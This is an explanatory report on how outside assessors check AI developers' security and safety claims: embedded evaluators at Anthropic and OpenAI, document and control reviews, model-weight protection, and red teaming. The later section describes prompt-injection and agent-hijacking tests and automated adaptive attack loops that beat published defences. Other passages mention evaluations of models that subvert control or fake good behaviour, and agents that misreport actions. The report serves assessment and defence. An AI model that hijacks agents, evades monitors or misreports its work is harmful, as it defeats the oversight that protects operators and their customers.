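Each assessor with a login is another person a thief could steal from or deceive. Hurel and colleagues identified seven risks of giving assessors access, drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts in a project that Google supported. Someone could steal the model, or reconstruct its capabilities without the weights, for example by training another model on its answers. Someone with deep access could also tamper with the model or learn to bypass its safeguards. The other three risks are familiar from ordinary computer security: an assessor could expose something by accident, a criminal could steal an assessor's password, or an account could stay active after the assessment ends.

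The severity of each risk depends on the type of access, so Hurel and colleagues give an indicative severity to each combination of the seven risks and six types of access, which range from simple queries to access to the computers that run the model. An assessor who can only send queries can't steal the weights, so a developer has little reason to demand the precautions that white-box access would justify. Hurel and colleagues also propose technical, procedural and contractual controls, and assign each to the developer, the assessor or both. These controls are based on old security principles, such as giving people only the access they need, ending it on time, and planning as if an intruder will get in.

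One way for developers to put this into practice is to keep the work on their own machines. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes an exercise that ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its agents. The researchers saw internal code and documentation and spoke to some technical staff. They used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, and had an escort on site. These precautions make leaks less likely, but an engineer may be more guarded with a visitor who has an escort.

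A developer can also limit which members of an assessment team have access. METR's researchers inside Anthropic work separately even from METR colleagues who have other projects with the company, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. But an assessor with a puzzling result then can't ask a colleague without access who would recognise it. The agreement gives people a strong reason not to copy files, but it can't physically stop them.

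Remote access lets an assessor test a model without receiving its weights. The assessor writes a test, the developer's computers run it on the model, and the assessor receives the results. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box access" when it lets the assessor run almost any calculation on the model. The assessor then has to trust that the developer's software ran the test on the right model. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise records too sensitive to share directly, though somebody would need to check the summaries.

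### How outsiders investigated the Hugging Face breach

The investigation of the July breach shows what outsiders can do with good access and little time. METR published its report in August. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR staff members and one researcher from another nonprofit did the work. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, or at most 18 working days among the three of them.

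They had far more material than three people could read in that time, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledge in their report that these agents have much worse judgement and are much less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote on X that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand, and often missed key details. He also admitted that researchers lack good ways to understand what AI agents are doing, and why, when many work together.

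Given these limits, the investigation is better evidence for the events it describes than for the absence of others. If an AI agent finds a suspicious message in the logs, a person can check it by reading that message, but checking the agent's report that the rest of the logs contain nothing of interest would require reading them all. Mother Jones is not a neutral source on OpenAI, since its parent organisation has sued the company, but here it is repeating what the investigators said about their own work.

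More access would not have solved this problem. The investigators needed more time, more people or better tools.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same, promising them "employee-like access". The two companies have since agreed to quite different terms.

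Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. According to Clubic, Anthropic worries that evaluators who may also work with other companies could leak the architecture, but it generally tries to share such details after an internal review when the stakes justify it. Apart from these restrictions, Anthropic's staff may talk to the team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk.

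METR's team is at the top of a system with three tiers:

1. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
2. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public.
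3. The third tier adds employee-like access to similar publication rights. Only METR has reached it.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists the four conditions that Anthropic thinks outside evaluation should meet. Evaluators need the expertise to notice when a test has failed, for example because a model is only pretending to behave well. They also need financial and operational independence from the company, enough access to learn how it trained its models and how its safeguards work, and freedom to publish. The first tier does not meet the last condition. Reuters reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

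OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying they would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". These would include source code and unfinished versions of models. Each organisation has its own task and terms. The two best-documented agreements, with Apollo and the research nonprofit Transluce, are much narrower than METR's with Anthropic.

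| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves the staff |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four questions about whether models undermine control over them | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Conversations with employees | As with a colleague, apart from the excluded subjects | Employees whom OpenAI has approved | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
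| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the assessor can say about its limits | Whether it thinks a redaction was justified | How limits and redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how this and any redactions affected its conclusions |

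Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training encourages models to subvert the systems that control them, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo receives code, data and the results of training runs for this work. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information just because it is embarrassing.

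Apollo's terms on interviews are unusually strict. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's summary of them. If an engineer mentions in conversation that someone switched off a monitor for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from published gossip, and a careful auditor would look for confirmation anyway. But an assessor may be able to learn about an undocumented exception, like the shop's weekend workaround, only from a person.

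Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce will work with at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about such models. Its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public may not learn of the most serious problem if it concerns an internal model. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the same committee. It accepts no payment for the pilot, and the two organizations intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

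METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. METR can set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. There is only a preliminary agreement for a second METR assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, work that OpenAI directed would count as first-party.

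OpenAI's terms are more open in one respect than they were in the summer, because Apollo and Transluce can tell readers that redactions have weakened the evidence. After the monitoring exercise in July and August, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. CNA reports that METR and Redwood could not independently reveal what OpenAI had redacted.

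Even when nobody can veto an assessor's conclusions, readers may be unable to check them. In November METR released a separate study of how fast Anthropic's AI development was accelerating. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had redacted a lot and accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

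### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Critics of OpenAI's programme mainly object that it is not what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). She said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

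Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI had recently fired him and two other employees who worked on safety, and he may resent the company for it, but few people know as much about what outside investigators need from OpenAI.

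OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can request official statements on things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's assurance work, wrote that assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

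The critics are right about the promise. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and it has no obvious reason to understate its access. Mowshowitz reaches the same conclusion about the programme but still welcomes it, because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the assessors are credible. He thinks it may well satisfy a different commitment, the White House Accord, which is a voluntary agreement between the US president and AI companies.

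Whether the restrictions damage the results depends on what the assessor is trying to find out. To judge whether OpenAI's alignment tests are any good, Transluce needs the tests, the transcripts and the models, which it will largely have. Slack messages would matter more to someone checking whether staff follow a security rule, because people complain about rules and describe their workarounds in chat. But a developer has reason to hesitate, because open access to Slack would expose passwords and customers' problems that employees have pasted into it.

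Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs criticizes Anthropic's arrangement in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, arguing that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell replies that banks get teams of examiners, rotating staff and processes that have been examined for decades. He expects METR's team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with what it is allowed to read. The Hugging Face investigators' reliance on AI agents lends some support to his concern. John Strand, who owns another security firm, was much more enthusiastic and hoped that other developers would follow Anthropic.

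### Who checks the weights and the network?

Most of this embedded work concerns alignment and safeguards, specifically whether models work against their developers' intentions and whether monitoring would catch them. These questions matter for security when an agent might exceed its authority or escape its monitors. But none of the four tasks in OpenAI's first phase tests whether someone could steal the model weights or break into the network. METR's remit at Anthropic is broader, since it can publish on incidents and company practices. Its team may come across security faults, but METR specialises in what models can do and the risks they pose.

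An earlier project was closer to a conventional security assessment. OpenAI gave CAISI's team early access to ChatGPT Agent so that they could learn how the system fitted together. In 2025, the team found an attack on the released version. That access was suitable for testing a product, but it would not have been enough to test how OpenAI protects its model weights.

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover information security, including the theft of models and user data, alongside misuse, unintended behaviour and social harms. To assess the security of the weights, an auditor would need to know where the developer stores every copy, which people and programs can read each one, and what the cloud provider's records show. The auditor would also need permission to attack the network, and staff who know how intruders get into data centres. METR's lack of access to Anthropic's model architecture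 would matter little here, because an auditor doesn't need to know how a model works to check who can copy its weights.

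## How do assessors check security claims from documents, interviews and controls?

Assessors reviewing documents and controls start with an organisation's claims about its own security and look for evidence for and against them. This is slower than attacking a system, but assessors can learn things from it that they can't learn from an attack, such as whether staff followed a rule every day for several months.

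Suppose the shop with the refund assistant now requires a supervisor to approve any refund above $100 before the request goes to the payment company. The shop tells its assessor that "a human oversees all significant refunds".

### From an assurance to a finding

The assessor begins by defining the scope. In GovAssure, a British scheme, independent reviewers check how government organisations have assessed their own cyber security. The UK Government's *GovAssure format example Independent Assurance Review Report* (2026) is a sample report on an imaginary Ministry of Ministries. It specifies one system, one year and one set of expectations, the "Baseline" profile of the government's Cyber Assessment Framework, so a reader can tell that the findings don't extend to the ministry's other systems. For the shop, the scope might be the refund software, the approval screen and the connection to the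 payment company, from 1 June to 31 August. That scope excludes the model company's servers, and the assessor should say so, or a reader might assume that someone had checked them.

"A human oversees all significant refunds" is too vague to check because the shop has not said which refunds are significant or what overseeing them involves. The assessor proposes a narrower claim: during those three months, no refund above $100 went to the payment company before a supervisor had approved it. A single $150 refund sent before approval would disprove this. If the shop objects to the words "no refund", the assessor learns that there are exceptions even before reading any documents.

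Assessors do better to ask for specific items, because a request for "your security documents" tends to produce a folder of policies. For a control that holds refunds until someone approves them, these items are the code that enforces the hold, the live system's settings, the list of people who can approve, the history of changes to all three, and the approval records. The assessor should also watch an engineer export the settings, because a screenshot sent by email could come from a test copy or from last month.

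Interviews help assessors check the documents, provided they see people separately. In a group, staff tend to settle on one version of events, often the most senior person's. In separate interviews, a supervisor may say that she reads every complaint before approving a refund, while a support worker says the supervisor clears the whole queue just before lunch. Both may be honest, but the times in the approval records can help settle which account is right. If the records show 40 refunds approved in two minutes, the supervisor could not have read every complaint.

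The assessor then checks whether the control exists, whether its settings match the description and whether it worked throughout the period. The code may show that the software can hold a refund for approval, but the live threshold may be $1,000 because someone mistyped $100. Correct settings today don't show that the control worked in July, when a programmer may have switched off approvals during a sale.

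To find out about July, the assessor needs records. Suppose the shop paid 600 refunds above $100 during the summer, and the assessor picks 60 at random and checks whether each was approved before payment. If 30 of the 600 were not, the sample has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If only six were paid without prior approval, the sample will miss all six slightly more than half the time. Software can often check all 600, which leaves sampling for questions that need human judgement, such as whether the supervisor had a reason to approve. A random sample is also a poor way to find exceptions that cluster, so an assessor who has heard about the weekend workaround should deliberately pick some busy weekends.

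The source of the sample matters at least as much as its size. The approval log lists only approved refunds, so a sample from it can never reveal a refund that skipped approval. The assessor should start from the payment company's list of refunds and look for the matching approvals.

The assessor's report should distinguish failures from missing evidence. An unapproved refund of $150 makes the claim false. If the shop deleted July's records, the claim is unproven, though the shop may have followed its rule. The British model report covers good practice, areas for improvement and specific recommendations. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors, without undue influence over the conclusions. For example, the shop could point out that an apparently unapproved refund was a bank reversing a payment, but it couldn't ask the assessor to call the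 remaining failures minor.

### Confirming a developer's work and testing independently

The developer or operator has often already run its own tests, and an outside assessor can either examine that work or do a new assessment. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the Forum's members, which develop advanced AI, use outsiders for both purposes. In "confirmation", the assessor examines the developer's methods and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. In a "robustness" assessment, the assessor chooses different methods, which may include attacking the safeguards as a malicious user would.

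The Forum's remaining category is "supplementation", in which outsiders provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks. They might design a test in a specialised field or help during a busy period. This can improve a developer's security, but the Forum says it is less about evaluating claims.

An assessor can check a claim in several ways, such as the shop's claim that its system withstood 500 hostile emails. Replication means running the test again. If the shop's script had counted a crashed program as a successful defence, the assessor might notice when the same emails produced a different score. A methodology review examines the test's design without running anything. It could reveal that the people who wrote the emails also built the filter, but it would miss the faulty script if the fault appeared only when the script ran. A holistic review examines the reasoning from the results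 to the decision. Even if all 500 attacks failed, the assessor might doubt that this justifies raising the refund limit to $2,000.

Replication is often difficult, although it sounds like the most rigorous of these methods. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it may require a nearly identical version of the model and complete records of the original procedure, including the exact prompts and scoring rules. Even a faithful repeat may give a different number because the model's outputs vary randomly. Assessors therefore usually replicate only selected results, such as those that are surprising or close to a threshold at which the developer would have to act.

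The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from such a threshold. This is sensible if the developer has measured the distance correctly. But the assessor is supposed to check that measurement too, and a developer that badly underestimates its model would also choose the lightest review for it.

Confirming a developer's results also limits the assessor to the questions the developer chose. If the shop never considered that a customer could hide instructions in a delivery note, an assessor could repeat the test with all 500 emails and never try that attack. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own measures and criteria instead of only validating a company's approach. Confirmation can still show which results deserve trust, and it makes use of work by people who know the system well, but it can't replace a test that the developer didn't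 design.

### The NCSC's method: claims, arguments and evidence

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has a formal method for checking claims, called Principles Based Assurance. Duncan A, then its technical director for assurance, explained the plan in *Making Principles Based Assurance a reality* in December 2022. The assessor starts with a principle, which describes an ideal. An argument breaks the principle down into claims, and the assessor gathers evidence that supports or rebuts each one. If the evidence rebuts a claim or only partly supports it, the assessor reports a risk that the product has not been shown to manage, which the customer then has to manage. The intended result is a statement of risk, which gives a buyer more information than a statement that the product complies.

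The NCSC's *Product Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT) Assurance Principles and Claims* (2025) applies this method to products that connect to the internet or other public networks. Its 18 principles and 70 claims cover how the maker designs, builds and updates the product, what the maker tells customers, and how the product works. The table gives four of the claims, with examples of evidence an assessor might request and problems that might remain.

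| Claim in the NCSC's list | Possible evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Default (and persistent) passwords are not used" | A fresh installation, with the assessor watching | Customers choose weak passwords |
| "Each third-party component is tested before being first deployed" | A list of components and dated test results | The tests are superficial, or the list is incomplete |
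| "Logs are auditable and retained for an agreed period" | Old log entries that staff retrieve on request | Nobody reads the logs |
| "Affected customers are informed" (of vulnerabilities) | Past notices and the dates on which the maker learned of each fault | The maker has failed to notice some faults |

A maker can assess itself against the list or hire a test facility approved by the NCSC. Accepted evidence includes documents, interviews and audits of test plans and results. If the evidence supports all the claims under a principle, the maker can say in good faith that it meets the principle.

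Meeting every claim under a principle shows that the product meets the principle only if the claims cover everything the principle requires, which is easy to overlook when every claim is ticked. For example, one principle calls for "logging and monitoring of security events" and has five claims under it: the maker has defined all security events, the product logs them, the logs have a defined format, the product protects them from alteration, and only authorised people can read them. None of these claims requires anybody to look at the logs. This is reasonable because monitoring is mostly the customer's job once the product is installed, but a buyer who saw that the product met the "monitoring" principle might think that someone was already monitoring the logs.

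The list is also meant for connected products in general, and none of its 70 claims mentions a model or an agent. The closest claim to one about prompt injection is "Data input to the software is validated". Validation works well for a date or a postcode, which has a known format, but an assessor of the refund assistant would have to ask what it could mean for an email in ordinary English. The method allows for this, because Duncan A describes a separate document for each product, in which the maker can refine the standard claims and propose new ones. The shop's claim that refunds can go only to the customer's original payment method would fit easily in that document.

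### What NCC Group's assessment of FIOR covers

FIOR, a British company founded in 2025, sells an AI Gateway that sits between a customer's agents and the systems they use. The gateway gives each agent a cryptographic identity tied to the hardware it runs on. It checks each agent's requests against the customer's policy and blocks any that the policy doesn't allow. FIOR hired NCC Group, a security company that runs one of the NCSC's approved test facilities, to assess version 26.2.

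Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* describes NCC Group's published report, dated 9 November 2026. Assessors grade each claim as met, unmet, in doubt or resting on an assumption. FIOR counted 72 claims, two more than in the April 2025 version of the NCSC's list, which the centre revises every year. NCC Group had a doubt about one claim and found none unmet or resting on an assumption, which leaves 71 that it considered met.

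NCC Group was not satisfied that FIOR had shown that people with disabilities can install, use and maintain the gateway securely, and it recommended testing against the standard web accessibility guidelines. Accessibility affects security because an administrator who can't read a warning on the screen may leave the gateway in an unsafe state. In its list, the NCSC calls for accessibility testing that demonstrates support for disabled users. Without such evidence, the claim would remain in doubt even if disabled users found the product easy to use.

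The result is good for a young company, but narrow in scope. The NCSC uses these assessments to judge whether a product can protect itself, not how well it performs its intended function, "security or otherwise". NCC Group's findings are therefore evidence about whether an attacker could break into the gateway, but not about how reliably it stops an agent from misbehaving, which is what a customer would buy it to do.

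If the shop put such a gateway in front of its refund assistant, a fraudster could hijack the assistant without attacking the gateway. The assistant would still have its genuine identity, and a $180 refund would be within the shop's $200 limit, so the gateway would allow the payment unless the shop's policy also restricted who could receive the money.

The assessment also assumes a limited attacker. The NCSC's *Assuring technology* says this kind of testing measures resilience against a "commodity threat", which roughly means attackers who use widely available tools. The findings apply only to version 26.2, so FIOR needs a new assessment for later releases.

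FIOR's advertising goes further than the assessment in at least one respect, by saying that no information leaves the customer's organisation. As Biometric Update points out, NCC Group's report documents outgoing connections from the gateway to a system that FIOR hosts, but doesn't specify what data they carry. The two statements might be compatible if, for example, the connections carry only updates. But the nearest claim in the NCSC's 2025 list is that sensitive data travels only over "trusted connections", which could be true even if some of that data went to FIOR. Customers who care where their data goes would have to ask FIOR directly.

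The process may improve a product as well as describe it. NCC Group's *Strengthening cross-domain product assurance to support Acubed IT's entry into international markets* (2026) describes an assessment, by the same method, of software that moves data between systems with different security classifications. Acubed's engineers had never written down much of what NCC Group needed to know, so they had to document it and support it with evidence. Some staff resisted at first, but Acubed's chief executive said afterwards that the work had made the product stronger. The paper is promotional and names no faults that the review found, but its account of undocumented knowledge is believable, and the written record would help Acubed if one of those engineers left.

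NCC Group's assessment allows FIOR to use the label "Cyber Resilience Assessed" but did not lead to a certificate. A buyer has to read the report to learn what was in doubt.

### Reviewing the protection of model weights

The weights of a leading model may attract foreign intelligence agencies and other attackers far stronger than those the NCSC's product tests assume. A claim that the weights are "secure" therefore means little unless the developer says which attackers it expects to keep out. The 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the American research institute RAND, proposed five security levels, each corresponding to a category of attacker. A developer reaches a level if its protections would probably defeat most attempts by attackers in that category.

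RAND's weakest category of attacker is comparable to one person with some knowledge of security, several days and up to $1,000. The strongest is comparable to a thousand specialists who work for years, with up to $1 billion and the resources of a state. The attackers in this table are RAND's, but the evidence is an illustration of what a reviewer could request at each level, in addition to everything at the levels below it.

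| Level | Attackers to withstand | Evidence a reviewer could request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Settings that show current software and a second login step for staff |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Dates on which the developer learned of vulnerabilities and repaired them; records of its response to alarms |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A list of every copy of the weights and every account that can read one; approvals matched to access logs |
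| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Inspections of data centres and suppliers; logs that the developer's own administrators can't alter |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Independent checks of hardware, buildings and staff, probably with a government's help |

Suppose a developer claims to withstand syndicates and insiders, and says the machines holding its weights can together send out no more than one megabyte per second. If the weights take up a terabyte, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy them over the network. The reviewer would look at the settings of the device that enforces the limit, ask who can change them, and read the history of changes. The reviewer would also check the cloud provider's traffic records to see whether the limit held. Then the reviewer would talk to researchers one at a time and ask what they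 did the last time a training run failed at night and they needed a copy of the weights elsewhere. If they say an engineer lifted the limit for an hour, the 11-day estimate no longer holds.

Even a perfect limit on network traffic would only delay a theft. An eleven-day delay helps only if someone detects the transfer before it finishes. An alarm on the first day would leave ample time to respond, but a check at the end of the month would be too late. The limit also wouldn't stop an employee from walking out with a disk, so the reviewer needs separate evidence about the building and the people in it.

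RAND's levels rank security by the strength of the attacker it can withstand, while Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels measure how much confidence an audit deserves. A developer could claim level 4 on RAND's scale and offer only its own documents as evidence. A claim of level 2 from a developer that let auditors verify everything would be more believable, although that developer's weights might be easier to steal.

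A modest claim is also easier to confirm, so checking claims alone could reward developers for promising little. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors verify a company's claims and also compare its practices with its own published policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. A developer that truthfully reported protection only against amateur attackers would pass the verification but do badly in the comparison.

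### Complete documents, insecure system

The main weakness of a document review is that an organisation can have every document in order and still be insecure. Documents describe the system people meant to build, which may differ from the one an attacker faces. The organisation also usually chooses which documents to hand over. Some of the claims in the NCSC's list are about the paperwork itself, such as "A test plan exists" or "An incident support plan is published". The shop could meet the second claim by publishing a plan whose emergency contact has left the company.

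Documents are still useful because missing ones can reveal a great deal. A developer that can't list the copies of its model weights almost certainly can't protect all of them. A tidy list is much weaker evidence of security, since it may omit a copy that everyone has forgotten.

Reviewers can look for omissions by comparing an organisation's records with somebody else's. For example, a shop's cloud bill may include a server that isn't on the shop's own list of systems, perhaps a forgotten test server with a working key to the payment company. The bill is a useful check because the cloud provider is less likely to forget to charge for a server than the shop is to forget to list it.

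Assessors can also trigger a control and watch it operate. They might ask for a test refund of $150 to see whether the software holds it for approval, then ask the supervisor to show what she checks. Giving little notice helps, because staff who know the date of a demonstration may follow the rule more carefully that day.

Assessors also need to check whether old decisions still hold. AISI had approved open internet access for its tests when models were weaker, and a reviewer who only confirmed the approval would have missed that. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that a finding lapse automatically when one of its assumptions stops being true. They suggest reviewing slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, examining the system again after a major release or incident, and monitoring settings continuously with automated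 tools. For the shop, a new model behind the assistant would be a reason to examine the system again.

None of these remedies shows what a determined attacker could do with the system as it stands. In late 2026 the NCSC launched a scheme called Cyber Adversary Simulation, in which approved companies study a customer's technology, plan a realistic attack and try to reach an agreed objective. Chris Ensor, an NCSC deputy director, said it goes beyond traditional penetration testing and control audits. The scheme is for critical organisations and is starting small while the NCSC gauges demand. It is meant to complement audits, and the findings of each can inform the other. For example, if a review of the shop found that the supervisor approves 40 refunds in two minutes before lunch, a tester would know when to send the fraudulent email.

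## How do assessors test a system by attacking it?

Assessors may suspect from documents and interviews that a fraudulent refund would get through, but somebody has to attempt one to find out. Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. Testers need permission and a plan before they attack, and afterwards somebody has to repair the faults and check the repairs. Testers also have to keep the attack from spreading beyond the test. In 2026, several tests of AI agents reached organisations that had never agreed to take part.

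### Permission and rules

In many countries, breaking into a computer without authorisation is a crime, even for a good reason. Testers therefore need written permission from everyone whose systems they will attack. The shop can authorise attacks on its own software, but not on the model company's or the payment company's servers. Even hostile emails to the refund assistant reach the model company, whose terms may forbid attempts to get round a model's safeguards. If nobody warns the model company, it might suspend the shop's account during the test.

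The rules should list the systems to be tested, the test dates, the accounts testers may use, and the staff who know about the test. They should also specify how testers must handle any real customer data they find. If the test checks whether the support team notices unusual refunds within an hour, the team must not know the date, but one manager must know so that nobody freezes the shop's bank account in response.

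OpenAI (2026) published a list of such matters in August, after two outside assessors' tests of its models went wrong. It planned to review how it agrees the scope of a test and decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It also planned to review isolation, passwords, monitoring, incident reporting and "stop conditions", which are events that end a test at once. For the shop, a stop condition could be a test message reaching a real customer.

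### Choosing goals and attacking the whole system

Testers take their goals from the threat model. With the refund assistant, they might try to send a refund to a stranger's account, get more than $200 for one order, or obtain another customer's address. Each goal tests a claim the shop wants to rely on. Getting the assistant to write a rude poem is easy and might embarrass the shop, but it doesn't show whether the shop's money is safe. Each of the three goals also has a clear test of success. For a refund, the tester looks for the payment in the records instead of trusting the assistant's reply, because a model can report a refund that never happened or make one without mentioning it.

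Testing the model alone would miss many important faults. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent worked only because the team combined ordinary software vulnerabilities with a hijacking method. When AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, it found settings in the finished products that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation, so a better moderation model would not have helped. The surrounding software can also stop an attack that the model falls for. For example, a model may obey a hostile email, but the shop's software blocks the refund.

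It is still useful to test the parts separately, because one strong filter can hide weak defences behind it. OpenAI switched off some protections so that AISI's testers could attack particular components. A test report should state which protections were on for each result, because an attack that works with some of them off may fail against the product that customers use.

Some tests use recordings of agents at work. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan collected 85 recorded sessions of coding agents and personal assistants. It inserted hostile text at a point in each session that an outsider could plausibly reach, then had the new model, Beam, continue from there to see whether it would carry out the attacker's goal in its next turn. This saves time because testers don't have to wait for an agent to reach the dangerous moment. But Beam has to continue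 from steps that a different model took, which can make it behave oddly, according to the report. The method also can't show whether the refund shop's own limits would stop the resulting payment.

### Fixed test suites

A buyer comparing security products needs the same test for all of them. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026) is a published plan for testing products that filter a model's inputs and outputs. It has 32 scenarios, 24 of which cover attacks and other failures, including hidden instructions in documents, floods of requests and attempts to extract private data.

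The other eight check for false alarms, which matter because a filter that blocked everything would stop every attack but be useless. One checks whether the product treats every 16-digit number as a payment card number, which would cause false alarms at a shop with 16-digit order numbers.

SecureIQLab gives a product full marks for blocking and logging an attack, 75% for only blocking it, 25% for only logging it, and zero for doing neither. It tests products with their vendors' recommended default settings and runs each case several times. Vendors then see the preliminary results and can dispute them with evidence. If a vendor shows that SecureIQLab set the product up incorrectly, SecureIQLab does a limited retest.

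An overall score can hide a serious weakness. If all 24 scenarios counted equally, a product that failed one completely could still score about 96%. SecureIQLab weights the scenarios by risk, so the real figure would differ, but the refund shop should still check how the product handled hidden instructions in outside text before looking at the overall score.

Vendors can prepare for a published test plan because they know the categories, the scoring and that testers will use the default settings. Some preparation is welcome because it improves the product, such as adding a limit on requests. It is less helpful if a vendor trains its filter on well-known examples of each attack and the filter then misses reworded ones. SecureIQLab makes this kind of preparation harder by publishing only the aim of each scenario and including some manual attacks.

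NSS Labs (2026), another firm that tests security products, announced a method in April that goes further in this direction. It covers eight areas, from prompt injection to speed, with hundreds of thousands of attack variations. Vendors do not see all the test cases beforehand, so they can't simply memorise the test. But the announcement does not describe adaptive attacks, in which testers work out why a product blocked an attack and then write a new one to beat it.

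NSS Labs also tests each product against the features its vendor publicly documents, so vendors have some influence over what the test covers. This seems fair to specialised products, but buyers have to notice which features are missing. A product that doesn't protect agents may do well because it never claimed to.

| | SecureIQLab's plan | NSS Labs' method | Adaptive testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a good result shows | The product handles known kinds of attack with default settings | The product handles many variations its vendor has not seen | Skilled people who studied this defence failed to beat it in the time they had |
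| What a vendor can prepare for | Categories, scoring and settings | The eight areas, and the choice of features to document | Little beyond making the product stronger |
| Comparing products | Easy | Easy if they have the same features | Hard, because each product faces different attacks |

### Attacks designed for the defence

In an adaptive attack, the tester designs or revises the attack to defeat a particular defence. This can greatly change the test's results. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) describes an experiment with AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated tasks in which an agent does office work, books travel, uses Slack or handles banking. In each scenario the agent has a legitimate task, but some of the material it reads contains hostile instructions. The agents ran on a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had been among the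 best at resisting such attacks.

The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and AISI then developed new attacks for this model using a random selection of the office tasks. They tested these attacks on the remaining office tasks, to check that they worked beyond the examples used to develop them. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the three other environments, which they were not designed for. An assessor who tried only existing attacks would have greatly underestimated the model's vulnerability.

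In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) similarly attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences' inventors had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the team's attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

The automated attacks work in a loop. A program proposes hostile text, tries it on the defended model, scores how close it came to success, and uses the best attempts to write the next batch. No single attempt has to be clever, as long as the score shows which attempts are getting closer.

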